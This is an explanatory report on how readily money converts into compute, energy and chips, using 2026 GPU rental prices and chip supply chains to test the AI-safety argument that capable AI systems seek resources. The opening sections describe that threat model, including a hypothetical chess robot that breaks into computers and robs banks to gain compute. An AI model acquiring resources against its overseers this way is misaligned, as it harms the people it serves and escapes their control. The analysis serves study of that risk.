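# How readily money converts into compute, energy and physical capacity today

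## What does it mean to turn money into compute, energy and physical capacity?

Many AI safety researchers expect very capable AI systems to acquire resources, almost regardless of what the systems are for. They reason that more computing power, energy and raw material would help with nearly any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to get them. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means.

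Statements of the resource argument often lump "resources" together, as though holders could swap one kind for another. Fungibility is the degree to which they can do so without loss or delay. Money is highly fungible when buying groceries, but less so when buying ten thousand AI chips, an electricity grid connection or a factory. Conversion friction is anything that makes such a purchase slower or more expensive, limits its quantity or closes it to some buyers. The more friction there is, the weaker the resource argument is for an AI agent that starts with only a bank account.

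### Why an agent would want resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them, and includes acquiring resources among them. He meant physical resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, lists space, time, free energy (energy in a form that can do work) and matter.

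Money is not on that list, but it appears in a later version of the argument. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot that values only winning games. The robot needs computing power to run and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both, if need be by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro treats both as worth having but does not discuss the rate at which one converts into the other. He does hold that acquiring resources sooner is better, because an agent can use them for longer and can keep rivals from getting them first, which implies that a slow purchase is worse than a fast one. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states the argument as a conditional: if having more resources helps you play better chess, try to get more.

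The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough to predict catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defenses do not establish a strong enough version of the thesis.

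More importantly here, Bostrom qualifies his own argument by noting that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, which depends on the available technology. With mature technology, an agent could use time, space, matter and free energy to serve almost any goal. His main example is a self-replicating spacecraft. The agent needs only one successful probe, whose descendants then gather the resources of the rest of the reachable universe. Under such conditions, even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop acquiring resources, since it could always use more to recount the paperclips, as long as acquiring them had no relevant downside.

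Bostrom adds that agents without the technology to acquire resources cheaply, or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. The same may hold for an agent with rivals of similar power, since those rivals may already have taken all the resources. So his confident prediction concerns an agent with mature technology and no serious competition. An AI agent buying chips in 2026 has neither advantage, so whether the prediction holds for it depends on what conversion costs.

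### A model with regions, actions and a pool of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe has *n* regions. At each time step, each region is in some state, the agent picks an action for it, and a transition function gives its next state.

The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. It can always do nothing in a region, even if it has allocated no resources there. A second function, the resource transition function, takes the resources in a region, the action and the region's state, and returns the resources the agent holds afterwards. Unallocated resources carry over to the next step. The agent chooses the feasible plan that maximizes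 the sum of the values it places on each region's state when it halts.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent technology as a set of actions that replace input resources with output resources, available only to an agent whose resource pool already includes the know-how. A purchase can be represented the same way, with dollars as the input and chips as the output. The resource transition function in their model would therefore include the conversion of money into computing power.

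Their central notion is the "cheap lunch". This is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one action yields something new. (If the plan needs no outside resources at all, the lunch is free.) They then prove three things about a region whose state the agent does not care about:

1. If a cheap lunch exists there, and it uses only resources that some optimal plan leaves spare, then at least one optimal plan draws resources from that region.
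2. If the resources gained there make possible a plan strictly better than the best plan without them, then *every* optimal plan does so.
3. The second result survives if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

The proofs are short and rest on the premise that resources only add to an agent's freedom of action. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain when that premise is safe. If a new set of options contains the old set, and the old options keep their value with no added penalty, then the best expected result cannot get worse. They add that acquiring resources in practice may take time, change the environment or provoke a response, and that the calculation should include those effects.

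The model can represent all the frictions of an actual market. When prices are high, the resource transition function returns less for the same outlay. A shortage is a change in the region's state, so the same action yields nothing once the agent has bought the stock. A refusal to sell makes the action unavailable unless the agent's pool contains a particular item, such as a license. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model space travel in this last way, with the agent's actions having no effect in distant regions until it has obtained and spent the prerequisites.

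The definition of a cheap lunch is hard to meet when returns are delayed. The paper's everyday example is a set of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. But the formal definition requires each time step to return everything that went in, so the panels qualify only if one step is long enough to both build them and recover the energy. An ordinary purchase fails the definition for a similar reason, since the money is gone until the thing bought has earned it back. The second theorem also requires the region to deliver at each step what the rest of the plan needs for the next one, so chips that arrive a year late do not meet the requirement.

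But waiting does not in itself make this agent worse off, because only the final state counts. The worked example, the Bit Universe, shows this. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy and spend one unit to flip a bit elsewhere, but it can do each at most once per region per step. This speed limit does not change the result. If there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, however many steps that takes. Omohundro's point that sooner is better would apply only if there were a deadline, a rival, or a valued region that decays while the agent waits.

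We can't work out how large these frictions are from the theorems, because the costs are among their assumptions. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, states that agents extract resources "provided the usefulness of the resources outweighs the extraction cost". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise observes that the model makes substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, including the rules by which resources generate more resources.

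Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that using Earth's resources would not be worth the effort, because each square meter of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, an average of about 116 watts. A high-end AI chip draws around 700 watts, so with panels that capture a fifth of the light, one chip needs about thirty square meters, plus batteries for the night. The energy is certainly available, but the estimate counts only the sunlight that reaches the ground. The panels, the land and the chip each have a separate price and delivery date.

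### From a bank balance to a running model

An AI agent's most direct need is compute, meaning computing power, without which it cannot run. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, compares compute with food, but notes that an agent with more compute can keep doing more, unlike a person with more food. It can run longer chains of reasoning, use more memory and form larger swarms.

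Most of this compute comes from GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed them to draw images, and they suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Other GPUs are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100; the H200 and B200 are later models. GPUs are usually rented by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. A job that uses 1,000 GPUs for a day takes 24,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $72,000 at a made-up price of $3 per GPU-hour.

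GPUs turn electricity into calculations and heat. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) emphasizes this physical side of AI and defines power in the textbook way, as energy per unit of time, measured in watts. A megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. An H100 GPU takes perhaps 1,400 watts, including its share of the rest of the server and the cooling, so a megawatt runs about 700 of them. A gigawatt, a thousand megawatts, runs about 700,000, and the largest AI sites are now on that scale. A data center is the building that houses the machines and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

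Someone who wants a model running on hardware that does not yet exist has to put together a chain:

- **Chips.** A factory must make the GPUs and the memory that goes with them.
- **Servers.** Another company mounts the GPUs, often eight to a machine, and links the machines so that thousands can share a job.
- **Building.** The servers need floor space and heavy cooling.
- **Power.** It comes over the grid or from generators on the site.
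- **Permission.** Local authorities, the grid operator and, for some buyers, export officials have to agree.
- **Operators.** People replace failed parts, schedule the work and keep intruders out.

The model itself is a file, and copying a file is quick. Everything else on the list takes physical work or somebody's consent.

The links are also complements, so a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. A company with 140,000 H100s and 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of them, and buying more chips will not raise that number. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats compute and energy as separate variables because limited electricity supply may leave one economy's agents able to do much less than another's, even if both economies adopt AI at similar rates.

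A modest buyer sees none of this, because the whole chain already exists in many places and cloud companies rent it out as a bundle. A customer's payment for GPU-hours covers the chips, building, power, permits and staff, and the customer doesn't have to deal with the grid operator. Some links can also be rented separately. For example, a firm that owns GPUs can lease space and power in another firm's data center.

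Renting compute moves capacity from one user to another without adding any. A new customer can rent idle machines without displacing anyone, but if the machines are busy, the customer has to outbid someone or wait for a contract to end. Beyond the existing stock, more compute requires new chips, buildings and power connections, so the buyer has to wait for construction. How readily money converts into compute therefore depends on the size of the purchase relative to the existing stock, and can differ between purchases of the same product on the same day.

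### Four measures of friction

Suppose someone wants to hire a van to move house on the last Saturday of the month. The van costs $60 on an ordinary Tuesday and $90 on that Saturday, a **price premium** of 50 percent. If no van is available until Monday, there is a **delay** of two days between when the customer is ready to pay and when they can drive off. The depot owns six vans, so a customer who wants ten meets a **ceiling on quantity**, the most that any offer will obtain by a given date. The **eligibility of the buyer** also matters, because a customer without a driving license cannot hire a van at any price.

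The same four measures apply to GPUs, grid connections and hired labor. In symbols, let *p* be the normal price of one unit, *π* the premium as a fraction, *d* the delay and *Q* the ceiling. An eligible buyer who commits *m* dollars then holds, once *d* has passed,

*q* = the smaller of *m* / (*p*(1 + *π*)) and *Q*.

The buyer receives nothing until *d* has passed, and an ineligible buyer never receives anything. Perfect fungibility is the special case in which every buyer immediately receives *q* = *m* / *p*.

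In practice the four overlap. The customer might still get a van on Saturday by paying another customer to give up a booking, which replaces a delay with a premium. A price therefore means little without a date and a quantity. The ceiling can also rise, because the depot will buy more vans if Saturdays stay this profitable. Economists measure this response as supply elasticity. Money may even get around the license requirement, since the customer could pay a friend to hire and drive the van, but the friend has to agree and the contract will be in the friend's name.

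## How quickly can money rent computing power that already exists?

Anyone with a credit card can usually rent a single GPU and have it running within minutes. Renting a few hundred takes days or weeks of asking around, depending on the month. Ten thousand GPUs wired together to work as one machine are hard to get at short notice, even for a company as rich as SpaceX.

### Where to rent a GPU

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines from many owners, ranging from small data centers to hobbyists. A customer opens an account, adds credit, picks a machine and typically has a login a few minutes later. Reliability varies, and connections between different owners' machines are slow, so a marketplace suits jobs that fit on a single server.

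A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Some, such as Runpod and Lambda, let customers start a machine from a web page, which also takes minutes if one is available. For a bigger order, the customer negotiates a quantity, a term and a start date with a salesperson. The negotiation can take days or weeks, and the start date may be months off.

The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others) add another step. Opening an account is quick, but a new account has quotas that cap how many machines of each type the customer can run. The starting quota for the largest GPU machines is often zero, so the customer has to request an increase. The provider may grant it within hours, take days to decide or refuse, particularly if the account has no payment history. Even with enough quota, the customer can't rent a machine if every machine in the region is in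 use.

Providers also rent the same machine on different terms. On-demand capacity is rented by the hour, without commitment. Reserved capacity is rented for an agreed term, usually at a lower hourly price. Spot capacity is spare capacity that the provider can take back, with two minutes' warning at Amazon and about 30 seconds at Google, so it suits jobs that save their progress often but not services that have to stay up. When demand is low, spot machines can cost less than half the on-demand price.

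Most GPUs cannot be rented with just a credit card. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market review from spring 2026, that customers rent most GPUs on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Large neoclouds want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three, while AI labs book the biggest clusters for four or five. Rentals under three months often use leftover capacity.

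A provider sets an on-demand price and leaves it alone, sometimes for months, while utilization, the share of its machines in use, rises and falls. It cuts the price if too many machines are idle and raises it if all of them are in use and it expects them to stay that way. SemiAnalysis considers utilization a better guide to demand than the on-demand price.

### Prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes a history of H100 prices alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite averages prices across the whole cloud market. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collected. All figures are in dollars per GPU-hour.

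| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
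| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

In 2023, when H100s were new and scarce, the composite was about twice the price of a one-year contract. It then fell by 57 percent in two years. Operators had plenty of machines and competed to keep them busy, and most people in the industry expected rents to fall further once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300 and their rack-sized versions, the GB200 and GB300.

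The midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour per GPU. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone with enough GPUs can run. Supply also tightened. Memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters.

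The composite hardly moved over the same five months, even though computing power was in short supply. The shortage showed up mainly in longer contracts and a lack of available capacity.

The B200's rental price rose much faster. The investor Tunguz reported that it went from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in April on an index from the data company Ornn. Ornn's figure for November 23 was $9.07, almost four times the March level, which is an unusual rise for a chip in its second year on sale.

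### What "sold out" meant

SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026 and reported that every other type of GPU was sold out too. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s (eight servers), half the providers they asked had none. Most also had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Customers with on-demand machines kept them running even after prices rose, because they doubted they could get them back. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers.

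Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September, so it did not help buyers who needed computing power quickly. Sellers could ask for larger prepayments and longer terms, and choose start and end dates that suited their schedules.

A determined buyer could still rent GPUs. Some tenants sublet parts of their clusters. Amazon still had B200s on the spot market, where customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour. Spot machines usually rent at a discount, but this was nearly three times the $4.95 that Ornn's index reached in April, even though Amazon could take the machines back at two minutes' notice.

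So buyers could still get machines that were "sold out", but no longer at the posted price. In terms of the four measures of friction, the ceiling on quantity at that price fell close to zero, and buyers had to choose between a delay of several months and a premium of perhaps 200 percent.

### The November 2026 price cuts

By late November the news had reversed, and SpaceX, which rents out part of the capacity it has built for its own AI model, Grok, had reportedly cut its rates. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a stock-forum repost of an article from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, gives the fullest account. According to the article, SpaceX had lowered the rent on small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, about what it charged Anthropic and Google for bulk orders. Small customers had been paying a premium because they had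 no alternative, and that premium had disappeared.

Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5, 23 percent below the H200 price of $6.53 on Ornn's index.

These reports all go back to one document, which SemiAnalysis sent to its institutional clients on Tuesday, November 24, so together they are no better evidence than that document alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces the English-language coverage, in which the news site The Information quoted the document and Benzinga carried details. Cailianshe relied on media reports published the following day. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, also attributes both claims to SemiAnalysis.

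Separate evidence supports the price cuts, though. Ornn's index, which is computed from completed rentals, showed the B300's price down 24 percent from its mid-October high by November 23, the H200's down 16 percent and the B200's down 9 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then posted that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SemiAnalysis is the only source for the Anthropic story, and it described a tenant letting a lease run out, which is milder than the word "return" suggests.

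It is less clear whether the market had turned. On December 4 SemiAnalysis added that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10 percent in November, for many contracts the first monthly drop on record, but it did not blame weak demand. As the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), rentals of under three years had been almost frozen for most of 2026 because nearly all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years. With so few deals, prices were distorted. Then several blocks of supply arrived at once, which let buyers bargain again: over 600 megawatts from an Nvidia program with smaller clouds, SpaceX's own construction, and about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had to give up under new US export rules.

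Some evidence does point to softer demand. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that its customers' spending on AI models rose 42 percent in July, but only 1.5 percent over August and September combined and 1.65 percent in October. Growth picked up again in the first half of November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. Both explanations can be true, and either way a small buyer could rent computing power much more easily in December 2026 than in March.

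### Why two price measures can disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of the hourly price of renting an H100. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 on October 16, 2026. The median advertised on-demand rate for that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29 percent higher.

EconoTimes warns against directly comparing the $2.74 that customers paid with the $3.53 that sellers asked. The transaction index gives more weight to bigger rentals, and big customers get discounts, whereas a median of listings counts a provider with ten GPUs as much as one with ten thousand. Cheap machines also rent quickly and may drop off the list, while overpriced ones stay on it.

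Two correct measures of the rental price can differ substantially. Suppose one provider rents out 900 GPUs at $2.60, another rents out 100 at $3.50, and a third advertises at $4.00 but rents out none. The average price paid, weighted by volume, is $2.69, while the median advertised price is $3.50.

SemiAnalysis builds two H100 indices, which measure different things. For the one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and takes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It then checks this range against actual transactions, including some it arranged itself. The index is stronger because SemiAnalysis is close to the market, but this also calls for some caution, since the firm has a stake in both the deals it brokers and the price data it sells.

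For the composite, software collects prices continuously from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. Every hour the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. It reduces each provider's prices to a single figure.
2. It rejects any figure that has jumped implausibly far since the last one. If a provider's feed is silent, it carries the last accepted price forward for a limited time.
3. It takes a weighted average in which hyperscalers count for more than neoclouds and marketplaces.
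4. For the H100 only, it blends in the contract survey, fading each new survey result in gradually so that the index does not jump.

All of this keeps the number steady, which makes it useful for writing contracts. But a steady number can mislead in a shortage, because a provider with nothing left to rent may leave its old price on its website, and that price can still enter the average. SemiAnalysis tries to limit the problem by choosing feeds that have tended to move with the market. Even so, the composite went from $2.82 to $2.80 between January and March 2026, as the machines ran out.

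The H200 was $6.53 on Ornn's index in late November, 2.4 times the $2.74 reported for the H100 five weeks earlier. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which doesn't seem worth that much extra. More likely, the two indices cover different sorts of deal, in which case a newcomer may have to pay somewhat more than $2.74 for an H100.

### What a million dollars rents

At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 365,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 500 H100s for a month of about 730 hours. For the same month, a million dollars rents 388 H100s at the advertised median of $3.53, or 210 H200s at Ornn's late-November price.

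Five hundred H100s fill about 62 standard eight-GPU servers. Many open-weight models fit on one such server, so the buyer could run 62 separate copies that don't need to exchange data, on servers rented from several providers in different places. In December 2026 the order would probably take days to fill, at close to the market price, whereas in March the same buyer would have struggled to find even the first eight servers. The order is tiny compared with the capacity changing hands in December, such as the H200 cluster that Anthropic is giving up, which is a hundred times larger.

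A buyer who only wants answers from a model can pay for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure usage, instead of renting hardware. This is the most liquid way to turn money into computing power. According to Ornn, Anthropic's average price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million tokens between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48 percent. A million dollars at the lower price buys about 1.3 trillion tokens. However, the customer has to use the seller's model under the seller's rules and cannot run a model of its own.

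### Ten thousand linked GPUs

Now suppose the buyer wants to train a large model and needs 10,000 H100s working together. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, they cost $27,400 an hour, so the million dollars lasts a day and a half. A month costs $20 million and a year costs $240 million. On longer contracts the seller typically wants about a quarter in advance, which is $60 million for a one-year contract.

For a buyer who can afford this, the main difficulty is finding GPUs linked by a fast enough network. Usually, each group of GPUs training a model works through its own batch of data and calculates how the model should change. All the groups then have to combine their results before any of them can begin the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the results take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 cluster built for training can move about 50 gigabytes per second in and out of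 each GPU, so sending that much once takes about three seconds. Over an ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes nearly two minutes, during which the GPUs mostly sit idle. Engineers split up the transfer and overlap it with calculation, and some newer methods exchange results far less often, but the difference in speed is large enough that 10,000 scattered GPUs are still much less useful for training than the same number on a fast network.

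Even a company that owns chips may struggle to use them together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, one of its data centers, to its other sites. SpaceX instead rented it to Anthropic under agreements worth $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to the share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026).

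The November price cuts largely did not reach this part of the market. Musk claimed that prices were falling for clusters of under about 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast networks, and rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX was also trying to rent. *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports posts in which Musk publicly asked for GB300s to run Grok and would accept only machines that were already switched on. SpaceX was short of compute that week even though it had gigawatts under construction.

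The investor Gavin Baker puts the dividing line lower, at 1,024 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that he found too little capacity for companies that wanted at least that many, even when they offered a premium over November's prices. Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so he too gains if people believe that chips are scarce. But his account fits with Musk's behavior as a buyer, which is harder to dismiss than Musk's remarks as a seller.

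SemiAnalysis puts the price of renting a gigawatt of computing capacity at short notice at up to $50 billion for one year. By its rule of thumb, 100 megawatts powers about 48,000 GB300s, so a gigawatt-year provides about 4.2 billion GPU-hours, at a price of up to roughly $12 each. It uses $3 per GPU-hour as a conservative figure for ordinary rental. A buyer who needs a huge cluster quickly may therefore pay four times as much per chip as one who can plan ahead.

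Buyers who can wait about two months can rent far more computing power. In early December, a buyer could book as many as 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, and negotiate the price. At $12 per GPU-hour, that order would come to $2.1 billion a year, which only a few companies could afford. For most of 2026, a buyer making the same request would have found almost no one renting out large clusters for less than three years.

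## How long does it take for money to become new chips?

A customer who books 20,000 GB300s for February is reserving chips that are already finished or nearly finished. Adding computing power beyond the existing stock requires making more chips, and a batch of AI chips takes about eight to ten months to get from the start of production to a working data center. In 2026, other customers had usually claimed the batch before production began. Building another factory takes from a year and a half to almost five years.

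### The production chain

Nvidia designs GPUs but has them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across, and builds up the circuits on it in layers over more than a thousand steps. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. TSMC then cuts the wafer into individual chips.

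Meanwhile, three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack thin memory chips so that the GPU can read data fast enough to keep computing. TSMC mounts the GPU and several of these stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers.

Manufacturers publish few figures for how long each stage takes, so these are approximate.

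| Stage | Who controls it | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | 3–5 months |
| HBM, made at the same time | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 5–6 months |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | 1–2 months |
| Server assembly and testing | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and a few others | About 1 month |
| Delivery and installation | Server maker and data center operator | 2–4 weeks |

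Nvidia starts this process before it receives orders. It held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, when the second quarter of its fiscal 2027 ended, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That was about four months of production costs. Customers at the front of the queue can therefore get chips in much less than eight months, though those at the back may wait far longer.

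Lead times vary by buyer. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated a wait of roughly three months for customers who could still find a new Blackwell installation. Deliveries of Amazon's latest order, for 2 million GPUs, run until July 2028.

### Which stage limited output in 2026

On Nvidia's August call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts would double the company's growth, but that Nvidia expected revenue to rise only about 70 percent in the fiscal year ending January 2028 because supply was limited. An analyst on the call took the forecasts to mean that demand would grow 100 percent. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said only that demand growth was much greater than 70 percent. If sales could double but rise by only 70 percent, about 15 percent of demand goes unmet.

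That estimate is uncertain in both directions. Customers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need, which inflates their forecasts. Nvidia will also raise its prices early in 2027, so the number of chips will probably grow less than revenue.

Memory was the most visible problem. Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further in 2027. She said supply constraints in general would last until January 2028, though CIO Dive reports that date as Nvidia's forecast for the memory bottleneck. When an analyst asked Huang for the key constraint, he talked about how far ahead Nvidia now has to secure land, power and buildings, and did not name a component.

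SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that customers had already booked essentially all of its 2026 output. In December, Micron announced that it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

TSMC was also short of capacity. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The shortage was worst for the 3-nanometer process, which is used to make Nvidia's newest GPUs.

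Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023 and 2024 but was less prominent in 2026. SemiAnalysis listed 3-nanometer wafers and several kinds of memory among the scarce items and did not single out packaging. TSMC has been spending heavily on packaging, which together with testing and mask making gets 10 to 20 percent of its $60–64 billion investment budget for 2026.

Memory and advanced wafers both limited output. It is hard to say which was scarcer, because memory prices rise quickly in a shortage, while TSMC has traditionally raised prices slowly and rationed capacity instead.

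### Why memory became so expensive

In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two standard types of memory to rise to several times their level a year earlier, roughly four times for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. AI servers, which also use HBM, use large amounts of both types, as do phones and personal computers.

The main cause was the AI build-out, as Kress acknowledged. HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so its growth made ordinary memory scarcer just as AI companies wanted more of that too. Manufacturers had also cut investment after prices collapsed in 2023, and they could not quickly build new factories.

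Nvidia initially absorbed part of the increase. In August it expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the quarter ending in January. It planned to recover some of the lost margin by raising its own prices. Buyers in 2027 will therefore pay more for the same AI chips, partly because of demand from other buyers.

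### Getting more out of existing factories

An existing chip can reach a new user in a few minutes if it is rented, or perhaps a few weeks if the server has to be moved. Making more chips takes longer, but a factory can raise its output somewhat without a new building. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was converting machines from its older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer work, moving production between processes and getting more wafers out of each plant. Conversion takes months, and the extra wafers then have to go through the remaining production steps, so a decision made in December 2026 would add few working GPUs before late 2027.

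The gains can still be large. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 21 percent more than in the previous quarter. But the company had arranged much of the supply long before, and some came from factories TSMC had only recently opened. Suddenly offering more money in August could not have produced that growth.

### Building a factory in Taiwan or Arizona

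Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip factories, has estimated that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The US estimate roughly fits TSMC's experience in Arizona, where the company started building its first factory in April 2021 and began volume production three and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2024.

TSMC's second Arizona factory is taking longer. TSMC announced the start of construction in December 2022. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that by October 2026 the company had finished the building and was installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027. That is more than four and a half years in total, with most of the last year spent installing and testing machines. The total exaggerates how slow American construction is, because TSMC pushed the opening back in 2024, when it was less sure of demand, though it has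 since brought it forward.

In October, TSMC also announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC already has several factories in Tainan and can draw on experienced builders and suppliers there, and it may have begun preparing before the announcement. Even so, the new factory's chips would not reach customers in quantity until the middle of 2028 or later.

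These schedules apply to a process that TSMC already knows how to run. Developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, and Wei told investors that there is no way to shorten this.

The factory also needs lithography machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each costs over $200 million. ASML delivered fewer than 50 in 2025, and customers typically wait 12 to 18 months. TSMC can order machines when it starts constructing a building, so both are ready at about the same time. Its finance chief said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance. A newcomer would have to wait behind TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers, then learn to run the machines.

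Money can fund many construction projects at once, and TSMC has nearly 25 under way. But it can't make any one of them open next month.

### Who gets the new chips

Nvidia and TSMC mostly allocate their output months or years ahead, to customers whose plans they know, so a new customer usually can't get to the front of the queue by offering the most money. Wei said TSMC plans capacity with its customers and their customers, using product plans that cover several years. This favors long-standing TSMC customers such as Nvidia and Apple.

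The shortage has strengthened TSMC's position. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly on its October call. Even investors who could pay for a factory needed TSMC's expertise to operate it. TSMC was negotiating with companies including Terafab, a chip factory project started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. It was considering using some of the planned factory's capacity, but only if TSMC ran the factory.

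Nvidia secures its supplies by committing to buy them in advance. These commitments totaled $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a company statement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. By August 2026 they had risen to $279 billion, mainly because of long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, from the Korean news agency Yonhap). In November Nvidia disclosed commitments of $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

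At Nvidia's rate of spending on production in the October quarter, $390 billion would last more than three years. Such contracts give suppliers a reason to expand, since they know someone will buy the output, but they also leave less for other buyers. A company that approached a memory maker with cash in December 2026 would be competing for whatever Nvidia and other large customers had not already reserved.

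Nvidia's customers do much the same. Amazon's order for 2 million GPUs spreads deliveries over two years. Nvidia has let some large customers with good credit ratings pay later than usual. By contrast, SemiAnalysis found AI labs and startups paying more than 20 percent up front to rent clusters for four years or longer, terms that had previously been unusual.

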